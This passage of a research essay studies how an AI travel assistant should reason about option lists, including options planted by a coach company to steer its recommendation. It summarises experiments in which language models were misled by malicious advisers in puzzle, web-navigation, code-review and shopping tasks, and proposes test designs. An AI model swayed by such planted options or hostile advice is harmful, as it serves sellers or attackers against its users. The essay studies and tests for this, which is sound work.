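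The two rows on adversarial inclusion show the drawback of this view. A planted night bus has no effect on an assistant that knows the coach company adds it to every list. An assistant that thinks the user wrote the list shifts as much as it would if the user had, so the company benefits from the same inference that helps honest users. Bayes' rule doesn't protect the assistant in that case, because a sound result depends on a correct assumption about who wrote the list.

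### Users who don't know the options or don't choose them

The calculation assumes a cooperative speaker who knows what is available, but many travelers won't know that a night bus runs on their route. If only half of each group know about it, the probability of listing it falls to 0.3 for budget-minded users and 0.05 for time-minded ones. The ratio is still 6, so listing the night bus is as strong evidence as before. Leaving it out is weaker evidence, because the user may not know about it. The probability of "budget-minded" then falls only to 0.424 instead of 0.308, so the predicted shift between the lists drops from 2.60 to 2.10 nats.

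The prediction also depends heavily on how often each group lists the night bus. If the probabilities were 0.35 and 0.25 instead of 0.6 and 0.1, the predicted shift would be only 0.48 nats. The shift could even reverse direction: if time-minded users listed the night bus often enough, perhaps to arrive before a morning meeting, its presence would be evidence for the train. The probabilities therefore have to come from evidence about how people write lists.

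Cooperation can fail even when the user wrote every word. An employee might include a night bus only to show a manager that the train isn't the most extravagant choice, or as an example of what they hope to avoid. Others paste in a friend's suggestions without thinking about what the list implies. The assistant could still use Bayes' rule, but it would need the probability that this person would produce this list, which depends on what they know and are trying to achieve.

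## The view that trust should depend on who supplied the options

On the third view, vigilance, a model should use what an honest user's list reveals without letting a planted night bus steer its recommendation. This view draws on psychology, including a 2010 review by the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues that distinguished a source's competence from its motives. Both matter for lists. The coach company may have the wrong motive. A booking site may mean well but know nothing about the person searching, in which case its list reveals nothing about that person.

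### When the assistant can't tell who wrote the list

In the earlier example, half of all users are budget-minded, and users list the night bus with probability 0.6 if they are budget-minded and 0.1 if they are time-minded. Now suppose there is a 0.5 chance that a third party wrote the list, and that this third party always includes the night bus. The bus then appears with these probabilities:

P(bus | budget) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.80

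P(bus | time) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55

The ratio is about 1.45, so seeing the bus raises the probability that the user is budget-minded from 0.5 to only 0.593. It would rise to 0.857 if the user were known to have written the list. Seeing the bus also raises the probability that a third party wrote the list from 0.5 to 0.74, because only 35 percent of users list the bus, while the third party always does.

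A night bus missing from the options is as informative as before, because only a user could have left it out, so the probability that the user is "budget-minded" still falls to 0.308. The table shows how the predictions change with the assistant's initial suspicion.

| Chance that a third party wrote the list | P(budget) with the night bus | P(budget) without it | Predicted shift between the lists |
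|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.857 | 0.308 | 2.60 nats |
| 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.308 | 2.03 nats |
| 0.5 | 0.593 | 0.308 | 1.19 nats |
| 0.9 | 0.513 | 0.308 | 0.86 nats |

Even a very suspicious assistant should therefore show a sizeable shift between the two lists. In the last row, nearly all of that shift comes from what the shorter list reveals. A tester who expected suspicion to bring the shift close to zero would wrongly count it as a fault.

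But suspicion alone does little for the user. Suppose only 40 percent of users are budget-minded, and half of the lists come from users and half from the third party. Compare three assistants that each recommend whichever option seems more likely to suit the user.

| Assistant | Right on users' own lists | Right on third-party lists | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the user wrote every list | 78% | 40% | 59% |
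| Knows only that half the lists come from a third party | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Knows who wrote each list | 78% | 60% | 69% |

The suspicious assistant puts the probability of "budget-minded" at 0.49 when it sees the bus, so it always recommends the train. Planted buses no longer mislead it, but it also stops learning from honest users, and the two effects nearly cancel out. Most of the benefit comes from knowing who supplied each list. An assistant that doesn't know could ask the user whether they added the night bus.

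### A rational model of vigilance

The calculation above assumes that the third party always adds the night bus. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, provide a way to predict a source's behavior from its motives. They build on the Rational Speech Acts framework, in which a listener interprets a remark by reasoning about why the speaker chose it. That framework normally assumes speakers want to help, while other models assume they want to deceive. Oktar and colleagues allow for anything in between.

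The model starts with an imaginary listener who takes every remark literally. After hearing a remark u, such as "the coach is the best choice", this listener takes an action a with probability π(a | u), and takes it more often the better the remark makes it sound. The speaker cares about the result to a degree that depends on their benevolence, λ, which runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. If an action is worth R_L to the listener and R_S to the speaker, the speaker values it at the *joint reward*:

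R_joint(a) = λ R_L(a) + (1 − λ) R_S(a)

The speaker then chooses what to say by considering what the literal listener would do in response:

P(u | R_L, R_S, λ) ∝ exp{ β Σ R_joint(a) π(a | u) }, with the sum running over every action a.

The sum is the joint reward the speaker can expect from the remark. β measures how reliably the speaker picks the most rewarding remark, and a speaker with a β of zero picks remarks at random.

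The vigilant listener reverses this reasoning with Bayes' rule. For each possible value of the action to themselves, they work out how likely this speaker would have been to make the remark:

P(R_L | u) ∝ Σ P(u | R_L, R_S, λ) P(R_L) P(R_S) P(λ)

The sum is over the speaker's possible rewards and degrees of benevolence because the listener may be unsure of both. If the speaker would have said the same thing whether the action was good or bad for the listener, the remark is no evidence of which it is.

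To see the model at work, suppose an adviser who knows the user's needs recommends the coach. Beforehand, the coach and the train are equally likely to be the better choice. The better one is worth 1 to the user and the other 0. A literal listener follows advice 90 percent of the time, β is 5, and a commission on coach tickets, if there is one, is worth 1 to the adviser. After hearing the recommendation, a vigilant listener should believe that the coach is better with these probabilities:

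| Adviser's benevolence (λ) | No commission | Commission on the coach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The commission affects how much the listener learns only in the middle row, where the adviser is half-benevolent. Without a commission, this adviser recommends the coach 88 percent of the time when it suits the user and 12 percent when it doesn't. With one, the figures rise to 98 and 50 percent, so the recommendation is weaker evidence but still informative. A fully altruistic adviser ignores the commission. A selfish adviser recommends the coach for the money if there is a commission and has no reason to prefer either answer if there isn't, so the listener learns nothing either way.

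The published model concerns statements about what an action is worth, but its reasoning also applies to lists if including the night bus is treated as the "remark". A selfish coach company gains when the user takes the coach. If it expects a trusting assistant to favor the coach whenever the bus is on the list, it will include the bus equally often for budget-minded and time-minded users. The ratio in Bayes' rule is then 1, as it was for software that added the bus at random. A company that relied on satisfied customers would have a reason to list the bus mainly for budget-minded users, but it could do so only if it knew who they were. Otherwise, its list would be no more informative about the user's priorities than the selfish company's.

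### How people weigh a recommendation

Oktar and colleagues first tested the model on 77 adults in the United States. Participants imagined that a stranger, a neighbor, a close friend or a romantic partner had recommended a credit card, and that this person would earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. People trusted the recommendation more when they thought the person was more altruistic. Some responses to the stranger fell below the neutral point of the scale, which suggests that people took the recommendation as a sign that the card was bad. The researchers' simulations had not allowed for harmful cards.

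The same three researchers then ran larger experiments for *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), with added scenarios about buying a house and taking a new medicine. The first experiment had 626 participants. Larger payments to the adviser lowered trust, but less so when the adviser was close to the participant. The model's average predictions for the 16 combinations of adviser and payment correlated with people's average answers at 0.94 to 0.99.

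But a much simpler rule did just as well. Subtracting the adviser's payment from their perceived benevolence explained 31.9 percent of the variation in individual answers, compared with 31.7 percent for the rational model, which had three parameters fitted to the data. The rational model was better only at predicting how the effect of a payment varied from one adviser to another.

The second experiment, with 555 participants, separated the two explanations by giving advisers and listeners a shared interest. In the credit card scenario, for example, they split the referral bonus equally. Larger bonuses now raised trust, as the rational model predicts. The model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with people's average answers in all three scenarios, while the subtraction rule's correlations were negative, from −0.21 to −0.59. A rule that added the payment would have fitted this experiment, but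 no single version fits both experiments. The researchers had explained the shared interest to participants beforehand and excluded 83 people who still didn't understand it, so the result is better evidence of how people use such information than of whether they would notice it unprompted.

This matters for assistants because a source with a stake in the choice can still be trustworthy. An assistant that discounted every option that carries a commission would be mistaken whenever the seller benefits only if the customer does.

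### Language models and the motives of advisers

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, used this framework to test language models in three settings. In the first, two players saw pictures of blue and yellow circles and had to say how many more blue circles there were than yellow. The second player saw a harder version of each picture, made a guess and then learned a number from the first player. The number was either deliberate advice or the first player's real answer, which the second player had secretly observed. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played against copies of itself.

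Like people, both models moved their guesses less towards advice than towards secretly observed answers. They also moved further when the players shared the reward than when the players competed for it. This shows that the models used information about motives, but the instructions made this easy by stating that the advice did not have to be honest.

The models were also more easily influenced overall when they reasoned step by step. With this reasoning, they moved more than 60 percent of the way to the other player's number in three of four cases, whereas people moved 34 percent of the way towards advice and 37 percent towards observed answers. Wu and colleagues suggest reasoning may amplify trust. Another possibility is that the models had good reason to defer. Their first guesses were right 16 to 43 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people, and they had been told the other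 player had seen an easier picture.

The second setting used the 16 combinations of adviser and payment from the human experiments, again for a credit card, a house and a medicine. Wu and colleagues asked each language model how good the recommended option was, how much the adviser cared about the listener and how much the payment would matter to the adviser. They then gave the language model's answers about care and payment to the rational model and checked whether it predicted the language model's rating of the option.

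| Language model | Average correlation with the rational model |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.911 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.876 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.788 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.716 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.705 |
| Llama 3.1-8B (small) | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.2-3B (small) | 0.349 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.326 |
| Gemma 3-4B (small) | 0.288 |

The four large models without built-in reasoning all had correlations above 0.78, and their answers correlated with people's at more than 0.92. The reasoning models ranged from about 0.32 to 0.72. DeepSeek-R1's average combines a correlation of 0.793 when the prompt addressed the model as the person receiving the advice with one of −0.141 when it was helping a user who had received the advice. The two OpenAI reasoning models also did worse as helpers, by about 0.1. The helper results are more relevant here because the travel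 assistant also helps a user. However, Wu and colleagues prompted the reasoning models only 10 times per condition, compared with at least 40 times for the others.

A high correlation shows that a language model's trust rises and falls in the right places, but not that it changes by the right amount. A model whose answers moved half as far as they should could still have a correlation of 1. And because the rational model used each language model's own ratings of the advisers, a language model that badly overestimated how much strangers care about others could still look consistent. The format probably helped the language models too, because they rated all 16 combinations in one conversation, which made it easy to see what was changing.

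### Sponsored adverts

For the third setting, Wu and colleagues removed brand and product names from 300 sponsorship messages in YouTube videos. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated the product, the YouTuber's concern for viewers and the deal's value to the YouTuber, each in a separate prompt. Correlations with the rational model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19.

Adding a sentence that asked the model to consider the YouTuber's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, significantly in eight, but the highest correlation was still only 0.31. Wu and colleagues think surrounding detail distracts the models. In support, they found that the rational model fitted the shortest quarter of the messages better than the longest quarter in 10 of 12 comparisons. In the other two, both correlations were practically zero.

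The drop may overstate how far vigilance fails outside the laboratory. Every message was paid for, so the incentives probably covered a narrower range than bonuses of $0 to $1,000, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation. The messages also described the products, so a language model that rated a product by its description could be behaving sensibly while departing from a rational model that considers only motives. Wu and colleagues suggest that the language models may have considered the source's competence. Without human ratings of the same adverts, it is hard to judge how poor a correlation of 0.19 is.

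### Players and advisers

The models in those experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models on ten Sokoban puzzles. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto goal squares and can get stuck for good by pushing one into the wrong place. One language model played while another, which had been given the correct solution, advised it. The adviser was told either to help the player or to make it fail. In a third condition, the adviser was malicious and the player was warned that it might be. In the other two conditions, the player was told only that the advice might or might not be useful.

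Players solved 88 percent of the puzzles on average with helpful advice and 37 percent with malicious advice. Robinson and colleagues gave each player a vigilance score. They counted the trials in which the player followed good advice or resisted bad advice, subtracted those in which it did the opposite, and divided by the number of trials in which the advice could have made a measurable difference. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a player that follows all advice or ignores all of it does not score high if the counted trials include both good and bad advice.

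| Player | Puzzles solved without advice | Vigilance without a warning | Vigilance with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | −0.42 | −0.06 |

Grok 4 Fast could solve almost every puzzle alone, yet bad advice often made it fail, even after a warning. Knowing the right answer evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will stick to it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, was much more vigilant once it knew that the adviser might be hostile, as it should be under the third view. GPT-5's score is not quite comparable with the others because it solved every puzzle unaided. Helpful advice could not improve its results, so its score reflects only how well it resisted malicious advice.

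In later experiments, Robinson and colleagues tested newer models on tasks closer to an assistant's work. The models were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. They had to follow web links without ending up on scam or malware pages, choose which of several code changes to accept, or pick the best of several second-hand listings.

| Task | Success without advice | With malicious advice | With helpful advice |
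|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Code changes | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Second-hand listings | 68% | 22% | 92% |

Malicious advice lowered every model's success rate in every task. There appear to have been few trials, since each model's success rate with malicious advice is a multiple of 10 percent for the listings and of 25 percent for web navigation. Differences between models therefore mean little, but the overall drop is large and consistent.

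The models could recognize the bad choices. When they rated each action, they gave an average of −0.47 to those the malicious adviser wanted and 0.54 to those the helpful adviser wanted. Robinson and colleagues conclude that poor judgment of the options does not explain the lack of vigilance. The researchers used these ratings in a procedure they call a "vigilance harness", which raised success with malicious advice from 31 to 67 percent across the three tasks. A simple warning raised it to 49 percent but made almost no difference for code changes.

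The harness also lowered success with helpful advice from 91 to 74 percent, close to the 71 percent the models achieved with no advice. Good and bad advice both had little effect under the harness, which is closer to ignoring the adviser than to judging when to listen. Similarly, the suspicious travel assistant avoided planted buses by disregarding everyone's lists.

### From bad advice to planted options

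All of these experiments vary the recommendation but keep the options the same. The experiment with second-hand listings is closest to the travel assistant's problem, but even there the adviser argued for an existing listing rather than adding a new one. A model that resists bad advice might still respond badly to a planted option, for at least three reasons.

An adviser who promotes the coach reveals what they want, and the scenarios used by Wu and colleagues even include how much the adviser will earn. The motive behind a planted night bus is much harder to see. The coach company adds the bus but profits from the coach, so an assistant that asks who gains from selling the bus will suspect the wrong company. It would have to work out how the bus affects its own ranking of the options and then who benefits from that. The results for sponsored adverts suggest that models may struggle to take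 account of motives even when the sponsorship is disclosed in the message.

The assistant may also be unable to tell who supplied an option. Lists of options often arrive as plain text, with the user's additions and the seller's mixed together. The prompt "a stranger recommends this card" identifies the source, which an assistant with a mixed list would first have to work out.

A decoy may also work without the assistant inferring anything about the user. If a slower, more expensive night bus makes the coach look better by comparison, it may still do so when the assistant knows that the coach company planted it. In the hiring experiment described earlier, a warning about decoys didn't significantly reduce either model's average bias. The rational model specifies how much an assistant should learn from a planted option, but it doesn't protect against influences that don't involve learning.

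Khan and P (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Antares-Smaug*. They found that adding a decoy option can shift some decisions away from the correct answer in models that choose from a fixed list. This doesn't show whether telling a model who added the option would restore the correct answer. The third view predicts that it would, at least where the shift comes from a mistaken inference about the user.

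If that prediction holds, a travel platform could help by labeling each option with who added it. In the example where 40 percent of users are budget-minded, such labels would raise the suspicious assistant's success rate from 60 to 69 percent. They would work only if sellers could not write them, because a coach company that can mark its night bus as "added by the user" gains more from a vigilant assistant than from one that ignores the list.

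## How to establish what an option set would reveal

The predicted shifts for the travel assistant all depend on invented figures, such as the 60 percent of budget-minded users who list a night bus. A tester needs real figures, because otherwise a defender of the assistant can excuse almost any shift by choosing convenient assumptions about users.

A little algebra shows how easy this is. Let b be the probability that a budget-minded user lists the night bus, and t the probability that a time-minded user does. If the coach suits every budget-minded user and the train suits every time-minded one, the predicted shift towards the coach is

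shift = ln[b / (1 − b)] − ln[t / (1 − t)]

The values used so far, b = 0.6 and t = 0.1, predict a shift of 2.60 nats towards the coach. An assistant whose recommendations go from 70 percent train and 30 percent coach to 36 and 54 percent has shifted by only 1.25 nats, but someone defending it could say that b is really 0.28, which predicts exactly that shift. If the assistant had shifted by 1.25 nats towards the train instead, the defender could have swapped these values of b and t, and if it hadn't shifted, the defender could have set them equal. A single pair of lists therefore can't refute the claim that the assistant made a reasonable inference.

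Testers can rule out a few patterns of estimates without knowing anything about real users. For example, an assistant that starts at 50 percent for "budget-minded" can't reasonably give 60 percent for the list without the night bus and 80 percent for the list with it, because the two estimates must average out to the starting figure. An assistant can pass this check and still be badly wrong about real users.

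*Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) describes how much an explanation based on inference can account for. In one experiment, participants repeatedly chose between two of three sound systems described with invented attributes.

| Sound system | Harmonic Range | Sound Depth | Acoustic Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 17 | 3.4 |
| B | 26 | 12 | 2.0 |
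| C | 16 | 29 | 1.4 |

Nobody knows what a good Harmonic Range is, so people can only judge each number against the other one they see. Option A beats B on two attributes, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Someone who cares about the attributes equally and forgets earlier pairs can reasonably choose A over B, B over C and C over A. A third of the participants made choices that no mixture of consistent rankings could produce.

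The researchers' analysis of rational inference predicted this cycle, so it wasn't just an after-the-fact explanation of an odd result. But someone who counted the higher numbers, without inferring anything about sound systems, would make the same choices. When a careful inference and a crude rule lead to the same choices, researchers need other evidence to tell which one produced them.

### Measuring the inference separately

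McKenzie and colleagues propose a standard called *dynamic coherence*. It requires the effect of the options on a person's choice to match the combined effect of how the options change the person's beliefs and how those beliefs change the choice. Researchers can measure both without looking at the choice they want to explain.

Drazen Prelec, Birger Wernerfelt and Florian Zettelmeyer did something close to this in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects* (1997). Participants first said how their tastes in several product categories compared with other consumers' tastes. They then saw either two products from a category or the same two plus a third, which was either a decoy or a more extreme product that put one of the others in the middle. They estimated how each product's quality compared with everything on the market, and made their choices a week later.

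To turn the estimates into predictions, the researchers placed products and buyers on a single line from low price and quality to high. Suppose a buyer puts her taste in cameras at the 55th percentile. When she sees two cameras, she guesses that they are at the 35th and 80th percentiles, so the cheaper one is closer to her taste. After seeing a third, more expensive camera, she revises her guesses for the original two to the 25th and 60th. The more expensive of the original two is now the closest match, so the method predicts that she will switch to it.

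These predictions accounted for two-thirds of the average context effect and about half of its variation between product categories. If adding a third product raised another's share by nine points on average, inference would explain six. The other three might come from another mechanism, or the participants' estimates might have been too rough to capture everything they had inferred. The estimates could also have exaggerated the role of inference, because participants who had thought about where each product stood in the market may have remembered this a week later and chosen accordingly.

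Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie avoided that problem in 2014 by using different people for the two steps. Their participants set salaries for applicants to a programming job that involved YT, a fictitious language. Both applicants had the same computer science degree. Applicant A had a grade average of 3.8 and had written 10 YT programs, while applicant B had a grade average of 3.1 and had written 70.

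Participants who saw only one candidate offered more to A than to B, but participants who saw both offered more to B. Psychologists had treated this reversal as evidence that people weigh the same attribute inconsistently. Sher and McKenzie thought people were learning what counted as a lot of experience. Someone who sees only A has no reason to think A's 10 programs are a poor record, but someone who also sees B does.

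To test this, the researchers asked the first group to estimate low, average and high numbers of YT programs among all the applicants. The estimates differed greatly depending on which candidates people had seen. The researchers then gave each person's estimates to someone in a second group. Although people in the second group each saw only one candidate, the salaries they chose showed the same reversal.

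The beliefs were therefore enough to produce the reversal, but they may not have been its only cause in the first group. The second group still saw numbers to compare. Someone who reads that a strong applicant has written over 100 programs may find 10 unimpressive by contrast, much as if a second candidate were present. A useful control would give people the same numbers but say they describe applicants for an unrelated job.

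Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, provide evidence that such beliefs cause at least part of a framing effect. People rate a basketball player higher when they read the percentage of shots he made than when they read the percentage he missed. They also infer from the word "made" that he is above average. When the researchers blocked that inference, the wording had less effect.

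A tester could adapt the two-group design to a language model by using separate conversations. In the first, the model reads a user's list and estimates the probability that the user is budget-minded. In the second, it receives only that estimate, not the list, and chooses between the train and the coach. Suppose the estimate is 80 percent when the list includes the night bus and 35 percent when it doesn't, and the model given these estimates chooses the coach 74 and 38 percent of the time. The difference in estimates then shifts the log-odds of choosing the coach by 1.54 nats. If seeing the lists themselves shifts the log-odds by 2.30 nats, the model's stated beliefs account for about two-thirds of that shift.

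This would show that the model acts on its beliefs, but not that the beliefs are correct. A model that took the night bus as a sign of wealth could pass the test perfectly while giving thrifty users bad advice. The estimates may also be distorted by the same effect they are supposed to explain. If a night bus makes the coach look better by contrast, the model may conclude that the user probably wants the coach, and the contrast effect would then look like an inference about the user.

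### Keeping the options and changing their origin

Another method keeps the options the same but changes what the chooser is told about how they were selected. The tester then needs to know the right answer only for a random draw, where the predicted shift is zero whatever options real users tend to list.

*Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation* (Schwarz, Strack and colleagues, 1991) gives a reason to expect the origin of an option set to matter. It assumes that both sides of an everyday conversation follow principles of cooperation and relevance. People who bring those expectations to an experiment will treat the information they are given as worth using, because someone seems to have chosen to provide it. Telling them that a computer drew the information at random removes that reason.

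Even small children consider whether a selection could have come about by chance. *Young children use statistical sampling to infer the preferences of others* (Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, 2010) describes experiments in which an adult took five toys of the same type out of a box. For toddlers aged 18 to 24 months, that type made up either 18 or 82 percent of the toys in the box. The adult played happily with the five toys in both cases, but the toddlers inferred that the adult preferred that type only when it was scarce in the box, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*.

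The toddlers' conclusion makes sense because five random picks would all be of the common type 37 percent of the time, but all of the scarce type only about once in 5,300 tries (ignoring the slight change in the box after each draw). But this experiment varied the contents of the box, not what the children knew about how the adult picked. According to Ryerson University's *Informal statistical inference*, Ma and Xu compared random with nonrandom sampling in 2011 and found that children as young as two could infer preferences from such evidence.

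Part of Cunningham's evidence that adults respond even to options they know to be random comes from Jahedi, who offered to sell people either one $5 Starbucks voucher or two for $4.20, and told them that one of the prices had been drawn at random. When the single voucher cost $4.00, 39 percent bought the pair. When it cost $4.40, more than the pair, 47 percent did. Fewer than 0.5 percent bought the single voucher at either price, so almost all of the pair's extra buyers must have been people who would otherwise have bought nothing. The log odds of buying the pair rose by about 0.33 nats because of a price that carried no information about what coffee was worth to them.

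Cunningham cites other evidence against explaining everything by inference. The digits of people's social security numbers influence how much they offer to pay for goods. Added options affect choices between monetary gambles, where he thinks it would be a stretch to say people are learning the value of money. When people judge a series of items, the previous item affects each judgment much more than earlier ones do, although in a random series recent items are no more informative than older ones.

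These findings are compatible with the two-thirds estimate if, as Cunningham suggests, people follow a rule of thumb that ignores how a list was made. Asking about beliefs reveals whether there was an inference, and changing the stated origin of the options reveals whether the inference depended on it. Doing both with a list that the prompt describes as random lets a tester separate two faults.

| Belief about the user | Recommendation | Likely explanation |
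|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The model correctly ignores the random option |
| Changes | Changes | The model treats the random option as evidence about the user |
| Stays the same | Changes | The random option affects the recommendation in some other way |

For the travel assistant, this method needs four prompts: a list with the night bus and one without it, each introduced once as the user's own and once as a random selection. Suppose the shift between the two lists is 2.0 nats when they are introduced as the user's own and 0.6 nats when they are introduced as random. The model's response then depends on the stated origin, which accounts for 1.4 nats of the shift. The remaining 0.6 nats look like an error.

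A defender who replies that the model didn't believe the prompt is again choosing convenient assumptions, but the tester can calculate how much disbelief the shift would require. If the program includes the bus half the time and the model thought there was a 10 percent chance that the user had written the list, a shift of only 0.20 nats would be reasonable. A shift of 0.6 nats would require the model to think the chance was about 30 percent. The tester can ask the model in a separate conversation how likely it is that the user wrote the list, and check whether the answer is close to 30 percent.

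### Choosers who calculate imperfectly

A shift in response to a random option might also be rational for a reason unrelated to the user. Howes, Warren and colleagues argue in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (2016) that a chooser who makes errors when calculating each option's value can do better by also comparing the options with each other.

The test uses gambles from an earlier experiment by Wedell. One gamble offers an 83 percent chance of $12 and another a 67 percent chance of $15, so they are worth $9.96 and $10.05 on average. A third gamble, the decoy, has both a lower chance of winning and a smaller prize than one of these two. It offers either a 78 percent chance of $10, which is worse than the first gamble, or a 62 percent chance of $13, which is worse than the second. In Wedell's experiment, about 20 percent of choices reversed in favor of whichever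 gamble the decoy resembled.

In the model, the chooser makes two imperfect observations. One is an estimate of each gamble's value, which in the simplest case is

M_i = p_i × v_i + ε

where p_i is the chance of winning, v_i is the prize and ε is a random error. The other observation is a set of comparisons that record which chances and which prizes are larger, smaller or about equal. The chooser then picks the gamble with the highest expected value given both observations and the range of gambles that it normally meets.

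Comparisons help because a gamble that beats another on both probability and payoff is probably a fairly good one. This can break a tie for someone whose estimates are too rough to separate $9.96 from $10.05, but it matters little to someone who can multiply exactly. When Howes and colleagues generated gambles at random, a chooser that used both comparisons and calculation lost less value as its calculation errors grew than one that used calculation alone. It also reversed its choices when a decoy appeared, but not when its calculations were free of error.

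The argument relies on numerical simulations, some with billions of sampled choices, not on an analytic proof. After the researchers adjusted three settings to fit Wedell's data, the model came within 1.2 percentage points of people's choices on average. It also reproduced a case in which people showed no effect, because the decoy's prize was smaller than both other prizes. When the researchers fitted the model only to reversals in the unexpected direction, it still predicted the main effects but overestimated their size.

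The simulations show that the habit helps on average when gambles turn up at random, not that every reversal is beneficial. Wedell chose his decoys to favor one gamble or the other, so the decoys gave no information about which was worth more. His participants lost almost nothing by following them because the two gambles had nearly equal value, but a seller could use a decoy to promote a much worse product. A rational chooser would give less weight to comparisons with the decoy if it knew the decoy was planted.

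This account also weakens one of Cunningham's arguments. Effects in monetary gambles may be hard to reconcile with the idea that people learn about their own tastes, but Howes and colleagues would expect them from people who make mistakes when multiplying. The voucher result fits their account less well, since it takes little arithmetic to see that two $5 vouchers for $4.20 are a bargain.

A random option reveals nothing about the user, but it could still help an AI model that evaluates options poorly. To rule this out, the tester can state in the prompt what each option is worth to each type of user. For example, the coach might be worth 8 points to a budget-minded user and 3 to a time-minded one, with similar figures for the train and the night bus. The model then doesn't need to estimate how good each option is, but it still has to infer which type of user it is helping. If the tester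 also varies whether the options come from the user or are random, each explanation predicts different results.

| Source of the shift | Prompt says the list is random | Prompt supplies the values and says the user wrote the list |
|---|---|---|
| Inference about the user | Disappears | Remains |
| Comparisons that make up for poor calculation | Remains | Disappears |
| A habit of judging options by contrast | Remains | May remain |

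### Observing what users list

None of these methods reveals how large the shift should be when a user actually wrote the list. To determine that, researchers need to know how often users with different priorities list each option.

Studies of how people choose defaults and descriptions show how to collect such data. In a 2006 experiment that McKenzie and colleagues describe, participants said whether they were willing to be organ donors and whether they thought others should be. They then imagined setting their state's policy and decided whether people would be donors unless they opted out. Those who favored donation were much more likely to make it the default. Because the researchers already knew each participant's attitude, they could see that the choice of default revealed it. Similarly, people are more likely to call a four-ounce container holding two ounces "half empty" if it used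 to be full.

Researchers could do the same for the travel assistant by recruiting people who are planning a trip, asking about their priorities, and having them write to an assistant in their own words. They would then count how many people in each group mentioned the night bus. If 60 of 100 budget-minded travelers and 10 of 100 time-minded ones mentioned it, the predicted shift would be 2.60 nats, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.8 to 3.4. A model that shifted by 2 nats would be consistent with that prediction. With 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to between about 2.4 and 2.8, and a shift of 2 nats would be too small.

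The main difficulty is establishing what people want without using the list or the assistant's answer. A company could look at which ticket each user bought, but the purchase may reflect the assistant's recommendation. If the assistant wrongly steered people who mentioned a night bus towards the coach, the sales records would seem to confirm that they wanted the coach. Researchers could instead assign priorities, for example by asking participants to imagine they are short of money. This avoids the problem, but people playing a role may write more obvious lists than people who really are short of money.

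The results would also apply only to similar users and requests. The habits of people booking trips, for example, reveal little about how employers put together a shortlist.

### What the user could have listed

A list reveals what someone wants only in relation to what else they could have put on it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they haven't noticed a cheaper pack with more peanuts in it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

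The robot in their model assumes that people usually, but not always, choose what they value most. If r_θ(c) is the value of option c to a person with preferences θ, the probability of choosing c from a set C is

P(c | θ, C) = exp{β r_θ(c)} / Σ exp{β r_θ(c′)}, with the sum running over every option c′ in C.

β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work back from the choice to the preferences, so its conclusion depends on what it includes in C.

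In the peanut example, suppose the shopper cares either about packaging or about quantity, with equal probability. The pack they prefer is worth 1 to them and the other 0, and β is 2. If the robot's model includes both packs as options, the purchase raises the probability that the shopper cares about packaging from 50 to 88 percent. If the model includes only the pack the shopper saw, the probability stays at 50 percent, so the increase comes entirely from including a pack the shopper never considered.

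Freedman and colleagues simulated this problem with routes across a grid that contained lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to them, and the robot inferred how much the person disliked lava and long journeys. The researchers then measured *regret*, which is how much worse the robot did than if it had known which routes the person could choose. Regret is negative when the robot's mistake about the available routes improved its result.

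| Routes the robot thought the person could choose | Could the person choose the best route? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some left out and some wrongly included | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some left out and some wrongly included | No | 2.06 |

Most mistakes did no harm, and the median regret was zero in every row. The high average in the last row comes from a few disastrous cases. Each type of mistake had 24 cases, and the worst case in the last row, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for about half of that row's average.

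Such disasters can happen when the person picks the better of two bad routes and the robot thinks every alternative was better than the one chosen. In one example, both routes were long and crossed a lot of lava, so the person took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed they had turned down shorter routes with less lava, and concluded they liked long journeys and lava.

A travel assistant could make the same mistake with a thrifty user who has heard only of a flight and a first-class train, and asks about the train because it is cheaper. If the assistant assumes that the user also knew about the coach and the night bus, it will infer that the user has expensive tastes. A tester who makes the same assumption will predict the wrong shift and mark down an assistant that correctly allowed for the user's ignorance.

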